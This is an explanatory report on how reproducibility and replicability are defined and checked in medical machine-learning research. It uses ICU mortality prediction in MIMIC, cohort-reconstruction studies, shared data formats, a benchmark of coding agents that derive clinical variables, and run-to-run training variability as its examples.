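# Reproducibility and replicability of machine-learning models in medical research, and the FAIR and Turing Way guidance on sharing code and data

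## What reproducible and replicable mean

Scientists use two standards, reproducibility and replicability, to check one another's results. A result is reproducible if running the same analysis on the same data gives the same answer, and replicable if running it on different data gives a similar answer. Both standards apply to medical research that uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers have built such programs to diagnose disease, recommend drugs and estimate a patient's risk of dying. Errors in this research can reach patients, because by 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 medical devices that use artificial intelligence, according to *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026).

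For about a decade, large groups of researchers used "reproducible" and "replicable" in opposite senses, which caused a good deal of confusion.

### An example: predicting death in intensive care

Suppose that researchers at a fictional hospital want to predict which patients in intensive care will die before they leave. They collect the electronic records of 10,000 past patients, with each patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results from the first day, and whether the patient survived. These patients are the study's cohort, the set of people selected from the records. The researchers want to use this data to build a clinical prediction model, which is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's present condition or future outcome.

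They divide the cohort. The records of 8,000 patients serve as training data: the computer makes a prediction for each patient, compares it with what happened, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error, many times over. The other 2,000 patients are the test data. The computer does not use them in training, so the model's score on them gives a fairer idea of how it would do with somebody new. A model can score very well on its training patients merely by storing their peculiarities. (Many teams also split off a third portion, the validation set, and use it to choose between versions of the model before the final test.)

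Besides the data, the researchers could share the code and the weights. The code is the full set of instructions for selecting the patients, cleaning their records, training the model and computing its score. The weights are the numbers in the model after training. Anyone with the weights and the short piece of code that applies them can compute a new patient's risk without training anything. Someone with only the training code has to train the model again, which requires the data.

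The researchers report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.85. This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen test patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. If 200 of the 2,000 test patients died, there are 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 possible pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, and the model ranked 306,000 of them correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

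AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every risk the model gave, so that doctors read 20% where they should have read 40%, would not change the AUROC. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review of research on a widely used set of intensive-care records, notes a wider problem: two models with similar AUROCs can differ substantially in fairness, reliability and clinical usefulness. Still, the original paper reports an AUROC of 0.85, and that is the number other people would try to confirm.

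### Four ways of checking the result

The Turing Way, an open handbook on reproducible research that began at the Alan Turing Institute, sorts checks by whether the data changed and whether the analysis changed. The table below applies this to the intensive-care model.

| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Same data** | Reproducible: a second team runs the original code on the original hospital's records and gets 0.85 again. | Robust: a second team takes the original records, writes its own software with a different kind of model, and gets about 0.85. |
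| **Different data** | Replicable: a second team runs the original analysis on another hospital's records and gets a similar AUROC. | Generalisable: several teams vary the hospital and the software, separately and together, and the finding holds up. |

The replicable category covers two different kinds of study. A second team could train a new model on its own hospital's patients to check whether the training method works elsewhere. It could also do what medical researchers call external validation, which means testing the original trained model on its own patients to see whether that particular model still works.

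The robust cell matters because different analyses of the same data can give different answers. *Foundations*, part of an online tutorial on reproducible computing, summarizes an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), who gave 29 teams the same dataset and the same question, about skin tone and red cards in football. The teams' estimates, expressed as odds ratios (where 1 means no difference), ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. About 69% of the teams found a statistically significant effect. Each team's analysis could still have been reproducible.

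The Turing Way warns that running different software on a different dataset, as in the last cell, does not by itself show that a result is general, and that many more steps are needed. Suppose a team at another hospital writes its own software for the intensive-care model, trains it on its own patients and gets 0.71. The difference could come from the patients, the software or both, and the team could not tell which from the score alone. A score of 0.84 would be welcome, but it would show agreement for only one pairing of hospital and software. In The Turing Way, generalisable results come from combining replicable findings with robust ones.

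A rerun that gives 0.8497 where the paper has 0.85 may or may not count as reproducing the result, depending on how close the two must be. *Foundations* offers three standards: a rerun can match to the last digit, match within a tolerance stated beforehand, or merely support the same conclusion. Miske and colleagues (2026), whose work the tutorial cites, rechecked published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. They reproduced 53.6% of claims precisely, and 73.5% when they accepted effect sizes within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. Anyone who quotes a reproducibility rate should therefore give the tolerance with it.

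### How the two words changed places

The phrase "reproducible research" comes from geophysics. Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford turned recordings of seismic waves into images of the rock below, and in 1990 it began making electronic documents that contained the software behind their figures. Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992), in *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, described how to check one. The checker deletes every figure marked as reproducible, searches for any that remain, runs the command that rebuilds them all, and looks at the pages. They wrote that judging reproducibility no longer took an expert because "a clerk can do it". Somewhat more than half of the 246 illustrations in the group's latest progress report were reproducible. Most of the others came from drawing programs, and some came from a parallel computer or from other sites.

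Claerbout's group worked on unique recordings and had no pressing need for a word for redoing a study with new data. Barba (2018) points out in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* that they did not deal with that case, but epidemiologists had to. In 2006 Roger Peng and colleagues used "replication" for independent investigators reaching the same finding with their own data and methods. They used "reproducibility" for a lesser standard, releasing data and software so that others can verify the analysis. They recommended it as an attainable minimum because many epidemiological studies cost too much to repeat or depend on an outbreak that is over. The Turing Way credits both definitions to Claerbout and Karrenbach, but the definition of replication is Peng's.

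Laboratory scientists already had a different meaning for "reproducibility". Plesser (2018) explains in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* that in analytical chemistry, repeatability is the agreement between measurements that one person makes in quick succession with the same glassware, while reproducibility is the agreement between measurements by different staff in different laboratories. Claerbout, by contrast, used "reproducibility" to imply that nothing had changed.

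The outright swap of the two terms seems to have started in machine learning. In a 2009 workshop paper, Chris Drummond used "replicability" for what others called reproducibility, and the other way round. Barba considers this arbitrary and notes that Drummond gave little more justification than "I think it reasonable". Plesser reads it more charitably as an attempt to bring computing into line with the experimental sciences. Plesser prefers Drummond's terms but rejects Drummond's argument that researchers should not concentrate on collecting the materials for reruns.

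The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, adopted the swapped usage in June 2016, when it approved a system of badges for papers whose results other people had confirmed. It took its vocabulary from the science of measurement. "Replicability" meant that a different team got the result with the original materials, and "reproducibility" meant that a different team got it with materials it had made itself. Barba objected that the measurement vocabulary does not define replicability, and that measuring one physical quantity several times is only a distant analogy for a whole scientific study.

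ACM later swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), its publications board voted for the change after the National Information Standards Organization recommended that the society match the usage of other sciences. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 follow version 1.0 and later ones follow version 1.1. If a second team had successfully rerun the intensive-care code, the paper would have earned "Results Replicated" in 2019 but "Results Reproduced" in 2021. ACM committed to leaving the originally badged documents unchanged, so readers have to check the date to know which definition applies. The comparison table in The Turing Way still shows ACM's earlier usage, and dates it to 2013, whereas Barba dates it to 2016.

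The nearest thing to a common standard came from the United States a year before ACM's reversal, in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The committee behind it defined reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability is obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. The committee reached these definitions through four questions, which work well on the intensive-care model:

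- Did the researchers lay out their data and code clearly enough for someone to check them?
- When someone does check, do the data and code give 0.85?
- Would a new study in the same setting find about 0.85 again?
- Would it turn up in other kinds of hospital?

The committee distinguished reproducibility, which needs no new data, from replication, which does. It expected reproduced results to agree almost exactly in many cases, but it treated replication as a matter of degree that may have no pass or fail.

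The National Academies' definitions differ from The Turing Way's in two ways. Under the National Academies' definition, a replication may use the same methods or different ones, while The Turing Way's requires the same analysis. The National Academies also define a result as generalizable if it holds in other contexts or populations, whatever software is used. If the intensive-care model were tested successfully in a children's hospital, the result would be generalizable under the National Academies' definitions and replicable under The Turing Way's.

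From here on, this report uses "reproducible", "replicable", "robust" and "generalisable" as The Turing Way's table defines them. The handbook, the National Academies and the current ACM rules agree on "reproducible", and Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, recommend the same sense after their own review of the field. Many authors use the word differently. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 machine-learning papers presented as being about reproducibility or a related term into eight different concerns, including how to pick the better of two models and errors in labelling data. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies, which this report calls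 replicability.

### Technical, statistical and conceptual reproducibility

Medical machine learning has a vocabulary of its own on top of this. McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, a survey of 511 papers, argued that getting the exact reported numbers back is only a small part of what people want from reproducibility. They set out three tiers. (In a 2019 preprint McDermott and colleagues had called the very same tiers technical, statistical and conceptual *replicability*.)

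The middle tier concerns chance. Training usually starts from random weights and processes patients' data in random order, so two runs of identical code can end with different weights. A random seed is a number that fixes the sequence of these choices.

| Tier | What a second team does with the intensive-care model | Cell in The Turing Way's table |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Runs the same code on the same records with the same seed, and gets the exact reported numbers | Reproducible |
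| Statistical | Trains again with new seeds, or divides the 10,000 patients differently, and gets an AUROC that differs only by chance | Reproducible, or on the border with replicable |
| Conceptual | Repeats the study in a new but comparable setting, such as another hospital, and the finding holds | Replicable |

McDermott and colleagues explain why each tier matters. A result that fails the technical tier cannot be demonstrated to anyone else. One that fails the statistical tier will not hold up under further sampling and ordinary variation. One that fails the conceptual tier probably depends on an unnoticed feature of how the data were produced, which may be missing where doctors use the model. They compare the statistical tier to internal validity in social science (whether a finding holds within the study) and the conceptual tier to external validity (whether it holds outside the study).

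The tiers fit the table only roughly, and the statistical tier fits worst. Changing the random seed keeps the data and method the same but slightly changes the result, and the table makes no allowance for chance. Dividing the same 10,000 patients differently is harder to place, because the hospital's records stay the same but the training data change. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos, 2022) borrows the tiers and counts a fresh sample of patients from the same population as statistical reproducibility, whereas The Turing Way's table counts it as different data and therefore as replication. Colliot and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the statistical and conceptual tiers is fuzzy, and they doubt that it can be drawn exactly.

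The robust cell has no matching tier. If a second team replaces the hospital's neural network with a simple regression on the same records, its work falls outside the statistical tier, which keeps the method fixed, but it has not moved to a new hospital either. However, Wu and colleagues list similar models and tasks, along with similar datasets, as examples of a new conceptual setting, which would put the swap in the top tier. Colliot and colleagues add a kind of reproducibility that has no cell, an older sense from chemistry that refers to how much a measurement on one patient varies between two scans.

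The standard for conceptual reproducibility also depends on how much the researchers claimed. "This model ranks patients at our hospital" is easier to uphold than "this model ranks adults in intensive care". McDermott and colleagues accept that a broader claim makes the tier harder to satisfy, but they still regard all three tiers as central to full reproducibility. Wu and colleagues disagree about conceptual reproducibility. They argue that a model can be valuable even if it works only for a particular group of patients, and that training on data from several hospitals at once can be counterproductive, because image models have learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from instead of the disease.

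A model built for one hospital may not need to work at others, but it still has to work on later patients, who are new data even in the same ward. McDermott and colleagues cite evidence that health models lose performance over time as care changes, at least when nobody has engineered their inputs by hand.

### Why a reproducible result can be wrong

Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020), in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, state that a reproducible study need not be correct. Reproducing it shows only that a group outside the original study could verify the results, because a rerun repeats every step of the original analysis, including any mistakes.

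Suppose the intensive-care records contain a billing code that clerks enter after a patient has died, and the researchers accidentally left it among the model's inputs. The model would rely heavily on that code. This is data leakage, in which a model receives information during training or testing that it would not have in use, inflating its score. Anyone who reruns the analysis on the same records will get 0.85, even though a doctor with a living patient would have no such code to enter. Replication at the second hospital might not expose the mistake either, if clerks there follow the same routine. Colliot and colleagues give a similar case from brain imaging. Many studies have found that the hippocampus is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. If an artefact distorted the volume in every scan of these patients, the finding would be wrong however often people had repeated it.

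Some critics conclude that exact reruns waste effort and could at best catch fraud, which is rare. Colliot and colleagues reply that errors are much more common than fraud.

a billing code among your inputs: only a reader who has both the code and the data could send the researchers that message. The matching 0.85 would not reveal the leak, but the materials that make a rerun possible would let someone look for it.

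Beam and colleagues say replication is often the ultimate goal, and is especially important for machine learning in medicine, which almost always relies on observational data. Such data are often biased, and a model can carry that bias into medical practice. Beam and colleagues want someone to at least reproduce a model, and ideally replicate it, before any clinic uses it.

Replication, they add, requires neither the original data nor the original code, because it examines whether the original phenomenon extends to new contexts and populations. In the example, the phenomenon is that first-day measurements can rank intensive-care patients by their risk of death with an AUROC of about 0.85, and any hospital with suitable records can test that. Wu and colleagues write that it is virtually impossible to investigate how new models perform in diverse clinical settings without the underlying code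 and data, but their claim is about testing a particular model on new patients, which requires its weights or the code and data to train it again.

Working without the original code causes problems even when the aim is to test the phenomenon. The second team must rebuild the analysis from the paper's description and will almost certainly make some choices differently. It then changes the analysis along with the data, which is the situation the handbook warns about. If the second team gets 0.71, it needs the first team's materials after all. Barba recounts that David Donoho, a Stanford statistician who took up Claerbout's methods, made this argument with colleagues in 2009. They argued that when two independent implementations disagree, the teams can find out why only if both worked reproducibly, so that they can compare their code and data in detail.

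## Selecting the same patients from the same hospital records

Reproducing a study requires its data, and hospitals seldom share patients' records with outsiders. An important exception in intensive care is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of databases that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built from the records of one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the newest database, which holds measurements, orders, diagnoses, treatments and clinical notes, without the details that identify patients. According to *M3*, a paper on software for searching MIMIC-IV, the database covers 364,627 people and 94,458 stays in an intensive care unit (ICU). Researchers can download it after completing a training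 course and signing a data use agreement.

Two teams can therefore start from identical records and still select different patients. For example, three papers predict deaths in MIMIC-IV, but *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) has a cohort of 65,366 patients, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) has 45,153, and *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) has 21,682.

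### From raw records to a model's input

A hospital database consists of many tables, with a row for each admission, laboratory result or nurse's entry. It has no list of study participants, so researchers write queries that turn these tables into one row per patient, with columns for the model's inputs and the outcome, making choices in each query.

Most studies exclude children, but they have defined "adult" as over 15, over 18, or 18 or older. The difference matters little in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, because release 1.4 contains newborns but no older children. Studies can also check age at different dates. *The Loss or the Architecture* (2026) includes patients who were at least 18 in their "anchor year", the reference year to which MIMIC-IV ties a patient's recorded age, but a patient's admission may fall in a different year. MIMIC-IV also records everyone aged 89 or older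 as 91 to protect their privacy, as *SurvBench* (2025) notes, so patients aged 90 and 100 have the same recorded age.

Teams also drop short stays. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tried to rebuild the cohorts of 28 earlier studies. They removed stays under four hours, since a prediction has little value for someone there only to prepare for surgery. Other teams required 17, 24 or 48 hours. One of the 28 studies, by Ghassemi and colleagues (2014), predicted deaths from the first 12 hours of data and again from the first 24, and reported 19,308 patients both times. The rebuilt cohorts had 28,172 and 23,442 patients. The second is smaller, probably because patients had to stay for the whole window to be included. A 24-hour minimum also removes everyone who died on the first day.

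Excluding readmissions causes the largest single drop in MIMIC-IV records. The database has 94,458 ICU stays from 65,366 patients, so a team that keeps one stay per patient loses 29,092 rows. *Chain-of-Influence* keeps the first stay. *The Loss or the Architecture* picks one hospital admission per patient at random, so nobody can repeat the selection without the random seed. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* selects one admission and then the earliest ICU stay within it. These rules can produce the same number of patients but different records for each patient. If a team keeps every stay, the same person can appear in both the training and the test data. Johnson and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split.

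The time window determines which measurements the model receives. Laboratory tests are infrequent, so Johnson and colleagues also accepted results from up to 24 hours before the window began. A team that ignored those results would have more missing values. Calvert and colleagues (2016) started their window 17 hours before the patient left the ICU or died. Clinicians could not apply that rule at the bedside, because they would need to know in advance when the patient would leave or die.

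The 28 studies also used eight definitions of mortality, including death in hospital, death within 30 days of leaving the ICU and death within two years of leaving hospital.

Finally, patients often lack some measurements. If a paper states only that the researchers "excluded patients missing data", readers have to guess which measurements were required and how many. Johnson and colleagues found a phrase such as "at least 1 heart rate observation" much more useful. In its cohort description, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* excludes patients with "excessively high missing data ratios", and a second team would need the cut-off to select the same patients.

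Mixed units can also change the number of patients selected. Suppose some nurses at the fictional hospital enter temperatures in Fahrenheit and others in Celsius. A team that assumes all the readings are in Celsius will delete a reading of 98.6 as impossible. If it then excludes patients without a temperature, it will select fewer patients than a team that converted the units first.

### Rebuilding 28 studies from their text

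Johnson, Pollard and Mark all helped to build MIMIC-III, so they knew the data as well as anyone. They did not contact the original researchers because they wanted to test whether a reader could recreate a study's cohort from the published paper alone.

They found 328 studies that used MIMIC, 27 of which reported a model for predicting death, and added nine from reference lists. They dropped six that used continuous monitor recordings or did not report an AUROC, and two whose patient selection rules they could not reconstruct. One of those two required identifying a type of respiratory failure from the text of chest X-ray reports. Dropping the studies that were hardest to reconstruct probably made the rebuilt cohorts look closer to the originals overall.

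The remaining 28 studies contained 38 experiments. For each experiment, Johnson and colleagues applied four exclusions of their own: patients under 15, invalid admissions such as those with no recorded heart rate, organ donor accounts (which hospitals often record as readmissions), and stays under four hours. They then added the paper's selection rules, along with any it seemed to imply, and counted the patients.

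By their summary, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the reported one in half of the experiments, though their detailed results show a difference that large in 17 of the 38. *ACES* (2024), a paper on software for selecting cohorts, understates the finding by citing discrepancies "of up to 25%". The rebuilt cohort was larger in 27 experiments, smaller in four and the same size in seven. The seven matches are weak evidence that the same patients were selected independently. Four of those experiments used a ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition, and the other three used a random sample of 11,648 patients, which could match in size without including the same people. The many oversized cohorts suggest that researchers often applied exclusions they did not write down.

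The table gives six of the experiments, from papers by Ghassemi, Calvert, Celi, Ripoll, Grnarova and Hug, each with co-authors.

| Study | Patients reported | Patients rebuilt | Deaths reported | Deaths rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghassemi (2015), deaths in hospital | 10,202 | 21,969 | not given | 13.5% |
| Calvert (2016), medical ICU | 9,683 | 18,396 | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| Celi (2012), kidney injury | 1,400 | 4,741 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
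| Ripoll (2014), sepsis | 2,002 | 2,251 | 21.1% | 39.6% |
| Grnarova (2016), deaths within a year | 31,244 | 29,572 | 12.1% | 24.6% |
| Hug (2009), deaths within 30 days of leaving the ICU | 10,066 | 10,696 | 17.0% | 6.4% |

The Ghassemi study has the largest gap in patient numbers, 11,767. Its seemingly clear rules, which select patients over 18 with more than six clinical notes and more than 100 words across them, produced more than twice as many patients as the paper reported. In the Calvert study, one possible cause of the gap is the phrase "medical ICU". Some patients stay in one unit while doctors from another service care for them, so a team can select by unit or by service.

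Johnson and colleagues' reproduction of the Hug cohort came within about 6% of the reported size, which they credit to a PhD thesis in which Hug described the selection in full. The death rates still differ by a factor of more than two, probably because the two teams counted deaths differently.

The Grnarova row shows how an unstated rule can do this. The rebuilt cohort is 5% smaller, but the share of patients who died within a year is twice as high. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the original researchers left out patients who died in hospital and thought the rule too obvious to mention. The numbers are consistent with this, because the Grnarova paper reported that 13.8% of patients died in hospital, and adding them to its one-year figure of 12.1% gives 25.9%, close to the rebuilt figure.

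Some of the mismatch came from how the studies were rebuilt. Several of the original studies used MIMIC-II, but Johnson and colleagues rebuilt all of them from MIMIC-III, which includes the same patients but takes admission and discharge times from a different hospital system. MIMIC-II also included severity scores, while MIMIC-III users have to compute their own, so a rule such as "exclude patients without a score" can exclude different people. The rebuilt results also appear to contain an error, because the figures for one study's deaths within two years are identical to those for another study's deaths within 30 days.

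A later experiment removed most of these complications by giving nine research teams the same clinical codes and software, so that only their reading of the selection logic could differ. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) asked each team to rebuild the cohort of one published study. On average, the teams matched the reference version on 4 of 10 inclusion criteria, and their cohorts ranged from a third to ten times the size of the reference cohort, according to results quoted in the statistics blog post *Forking paths in medical research! A study with 9 research teams* (2023).

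### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Johnson and colleagues also trained two simple models on each rebuilt cohort, without tuning either. Logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, equalled or beat the best published AUROC in 64% of cases. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, did so in 82%.

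These percentages alone don't show that the more elaborate published models added little, because AUROC depends on the patients as well as the model. Suppose a model gets an AUROC of 0.80 on 100 patients who died and 900 who survived, which makes 90,000 pairs. Another team then relaxes the selection rules and adds 900 survivors who were never very ill. This creates another 90,000 pairs, and the same model ranks 98% of them correctly. Its AUROC rises to 0.89, the average of the two, although the model is unchanged. A rebuilt cohort with twice as many patients could raise the score in the same way, or lower it if the additional patients were hard to rank.

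The four experiments on the 2012 competition data come closest to a fair test. Logistic regression (0.827) beat only one of the four published scores. Gradient boosting (0.846) beat three, one of them by 0.0004. The data may still have differed, because two of the papers reported a death rate equal to 554 deaths and the rebuilt data had 574.

Johnson and colleagues cautioned that the difficulty of reproduction confounds a direct comparison, and that many of the original researchers had used death prediction only as a sanity check on a model built for something else. Later authors have been less careful. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026), for example, cites the study as evidence that neural networks' advantage over boosted trees "often reversed upon reproduction".

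Pollet and McDermott avoided this problem by having AI coding agents rewrite 12 algorithms to a common interface, then training and testing them on the same patients and the same 40 prediction tasks, drawn from MIMIC-IV and a second public database. Gradient-boosted trees with a very wide table of inputs had the highest average AUROC in all four groups of tasks, while logistic regression with the same kind of inputs ranked in the bottom three in every group. The comparison therefore supported the case for boosted trees but not for logistic regression. Pollet and McDermott warn that their versions may contain errors, and they did not consult the original developers.

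Half of their tasks had no clinical purpose and only required the agents' models to predict whether a randomly chosen code would appear in a patient's record within a random period. Even so, 76% to 92% of pairs of algorithms ranked in the same order across the groups of tasks. If the aim is only to rank algorithms, the choice of task and cohort may matter less than whether everyone uses the same ones. Measuring how well a model predicts death in a particular hospital still requires the right patients.

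### Shared definitions and shared formats

*The MIMIC Code Repository* (Johnson, Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes a public collection of code that the MIMIC team created so that researchers would not each have to write their own queries. The collection contains scripts that compute severity scores, detect sepsis and work out when a patient was on a ventilator. Each version of a script has a unique identifier, called a commit hash. If researchers cite the hash, readers can download the exact code they used, even if it has since changed.

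The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 (worst) to 15 (best), is an example of why such scripts are useful. Under the rules of one common organ-failure score, doctors should record 15 when sedation makes a patient impossible to assess. Staff in the MIMIC hospital usually recorded 3 and noted that they could not assess the patient. A researcher who uses the 3 as recorded will treat a sedated patient as deeply comatose. The repository's script detects these cases and changes the 3 to 15, which greatly affects how well the organ-failure score identifies the patients who die.

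The repository's scripts define clinical concepts, but each team still decides which patients to exclude. PhysioNet's *MIMIC derived data code repository*, a page on the site that distributes MIMIC, states that users have agreed to contribute their code when they publish results, yet Johnson, Pollard and Mark found open code for only 3 of the 28 papers they examined. Even when code is shared, selecting a cohort can take thousands of lines of it, and *Reproducibility of real world evidence studies using clinical practice data* points out that readers may struggle to tell from them what the researchers intended.

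A second remedy is to store every hospital's records in the same format, so that one query works everywhere. The best-known format is the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) Common Data Model, which prescribes a set of tables and standard vocabularies for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* explains that converting a hospital's records requires people to match many of its local codes to the standard ones by hand. Stanford releases its own patient datasets in OMOP, but Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI* notes that the format suits statistical analysis better than training large models.

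Stanford researchers therefore helped to develop MEDS, the Medical Event Data Standard. Arnrich, Choi and colleagues describe it as a deliberately minimal format in *Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS)*. Each patient's record becomes a single timeline of events, such as a drug order or a blood test, each with a time and a code. The main aim is to let researchers move a training program from one dataset to another without rewriting it. The full description appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* on 28 May 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework*. Wu and colleagues wrote earlier in 2026 that adoption of both OMOP and MEDS was still incomplete.

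Neither format specifies who belongs in a study, so two teams with identical MEDS files can still set different rules for minimum stays and readmissions. *ACES* provides a small language for writing selection rules in a file that other teams can run on their own data, and *SurvBench* keeps its cohort rules in a similar configuration file. Because databases differ, Pollet and McDermott still had to write separate files for each one to match its events to the inputs that some of their models needed, and they dropped or changed tasks where the two databases recorded different things.

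### Can coding agents rebuild the definitions?

Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code by themselves, could take over much of this work. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they reproduce standard definitions from clinical records. In each of its 28 tasks, the agent derives one variable, such as an organ-failure score or a list of patients with sepsis. Twenty-six tasks use MIMIC-IV and two use eICU, a database from many American hospitals. Ill and colleagues removed the reference answers, most of them adapted from the MIMIC Code Repository, and compared each agent's table with them.

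In one condition, an agent received the database and a description of the task. In the other, it also received a written procedure with the clinical rules, time windows, relevant item codes and treatment of missing values. Two clinicians reviewed each procedure. The score is the average share of values that match the reference, with a penalty for surplus rows. For example, if an agent returns the 100 reference rows plus 10 that do not belong, and 88 values in a column are correct, that column scores 88/110, or 0.8. A strict pass requires the agent to return the right rows and meet the matching threshold for every column.

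| Models | Measure | Without procedure | With procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.5 | Average score | 0.703 | 0.839 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.5 | Strict passes | 13 of 280 | 25 of 280 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | Average score | 0.747 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | Strict passes | 25 of 280 | 37 of 280 |

The procedures raised the GPT models' scores on 26 of the 28 tasks, but very few runs reproduced a definition completely. Ill and colleagues then tested which part of the procedures helped, and found that most of the benefit came from stating the clinical rules completely. A procedure for the wrong task made no difference (0.554 against 0.553 without one), so the gain did not come from extra text alone. Complete clinical rules in plain language, without database codes, raised the score on eight tasks from 0.606 to 0.767. The full procedure reached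 0.792, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

On ten tasks, the agents' average score was almost the same with the reference code (0.837) as with the written procedure (0.833), but 49 of 100 runs with the code passed every check, against 7 of 100 with the procedure. The agents could not always run the code as it stood, because Ill and colleagues had removed some of the tables it relied on. The researchers had also chosen these ten tasks because procedures had helped most there in earlier runs, so the result may not apply to all 28 tasks.

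The procedures did little to help agents choose the right rows. Average agreement on rows rose only from 0.962 to 0.965, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was high because many tasks require one row per ICU stay, which is easy to get right. Agents did worse when they had to work out which events or patients qualified, as in the tasks on sepsis, ventilation and suspected infection that started from raw tables.

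Suspected infection, for example, means that a doctor ordered an antibiotic and staff took a culture sample no more than 72 hours before it or 24 hours after it. If several samples qualify, the reference uses the earliest one taken before the antibiotic, or the earliest one after it if there is none before. Agents given a ready-made antibiotic table returned the right rows. The procedure raised their score from 0.720 to 0.820, mainly because agents using it matched more antibiotics to the right sample, but none of the ten runs in either condition passed every check. When agents had to build the table themselves, agreement on rows was 0.725 without the procedure and 0.865 with it.

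A perfect score would show only that an agent had followed the reference, which can itself be questionable. The clinicians who reviewed the tasks found that the reference can overstate infections because it counts so many kinds of culture. It also treats missing parts of the organ-failure score as normal and omits the drug angiotensin II when calculating blood-pressure support, so an agent that included the drug could lose marks for a medically better answer.

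## Training the same model twice

A second team could select the same 10,000 patients from the fictional hospital's records, run the original code and still get a different model. Training involves random choices, software libraries fill in settings that the researchers never wrote down, and computers round numbers. Any of these can change the model's weights, and therefore its AUROC and the risk it predicts for each patient.

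### The data split

The first random choice decides which 8,000 patients the model trains on and which 2,000 test it. *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance* covers models that predict whether people with liver cancer will die within a year. The researchers made six different 80/20 splits and repeated the whole procedure for each, including the search for the best settings. The AUROC of their random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, ranged from 0.731 to 0.892. The single split they had begun with happened to give scores towards the top of the range for all three types of model they tried.

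The result from a single data split can be close to the average over many splits. In *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*, researchers predicted whether bleeding around the brain would return after surgery. With the settings fixed, the AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804 across 20 splits. Their original result of 0.688 was close to the mean of 0.707.

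The spread tends to be wide when few patients have the outcome. In *Causality-Guided Machine Learning for Retinoblastoma Survival Prediction*, researchers used ten seeds to rerun another team's survival model for a rare eye cancer. Each validation set contained only 5 to 13 events, and the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. One run produced an AUROC slightly above 1, which is impossible, and the researchers attributed this to the sparse events. By contrast, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) was 0.023 over 50 splits in *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for mortality prediction*, a study of intensive-care patients with lung cancer in MIMIC-IV, and 0.01 over 20 splits in the hospital-wide *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records*.

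Saving a list of the patients in each part of the split takes almost no effort and lets other teams repeat the result. But they need to try more splits to find out whether the first one gave an unusually good result by chance.

### Starting weights and the order of the patients

Neural networks that start from different random weights finish with different ones, and many of those finishing points fit the data about equally well.

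Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, isolated this effect by training 50 copies of each of four networks on each of five sets of medical images, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. On breast ultrasound images, the accuracy of one network differed by up to 16% between copies. Yet in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, a statistical test found no reliable difference between the copies, so none could be identified as the best. Some copies disagreed on 1.2% of the blood-cell images in one combination and on half of the breast ultrasound images in another.

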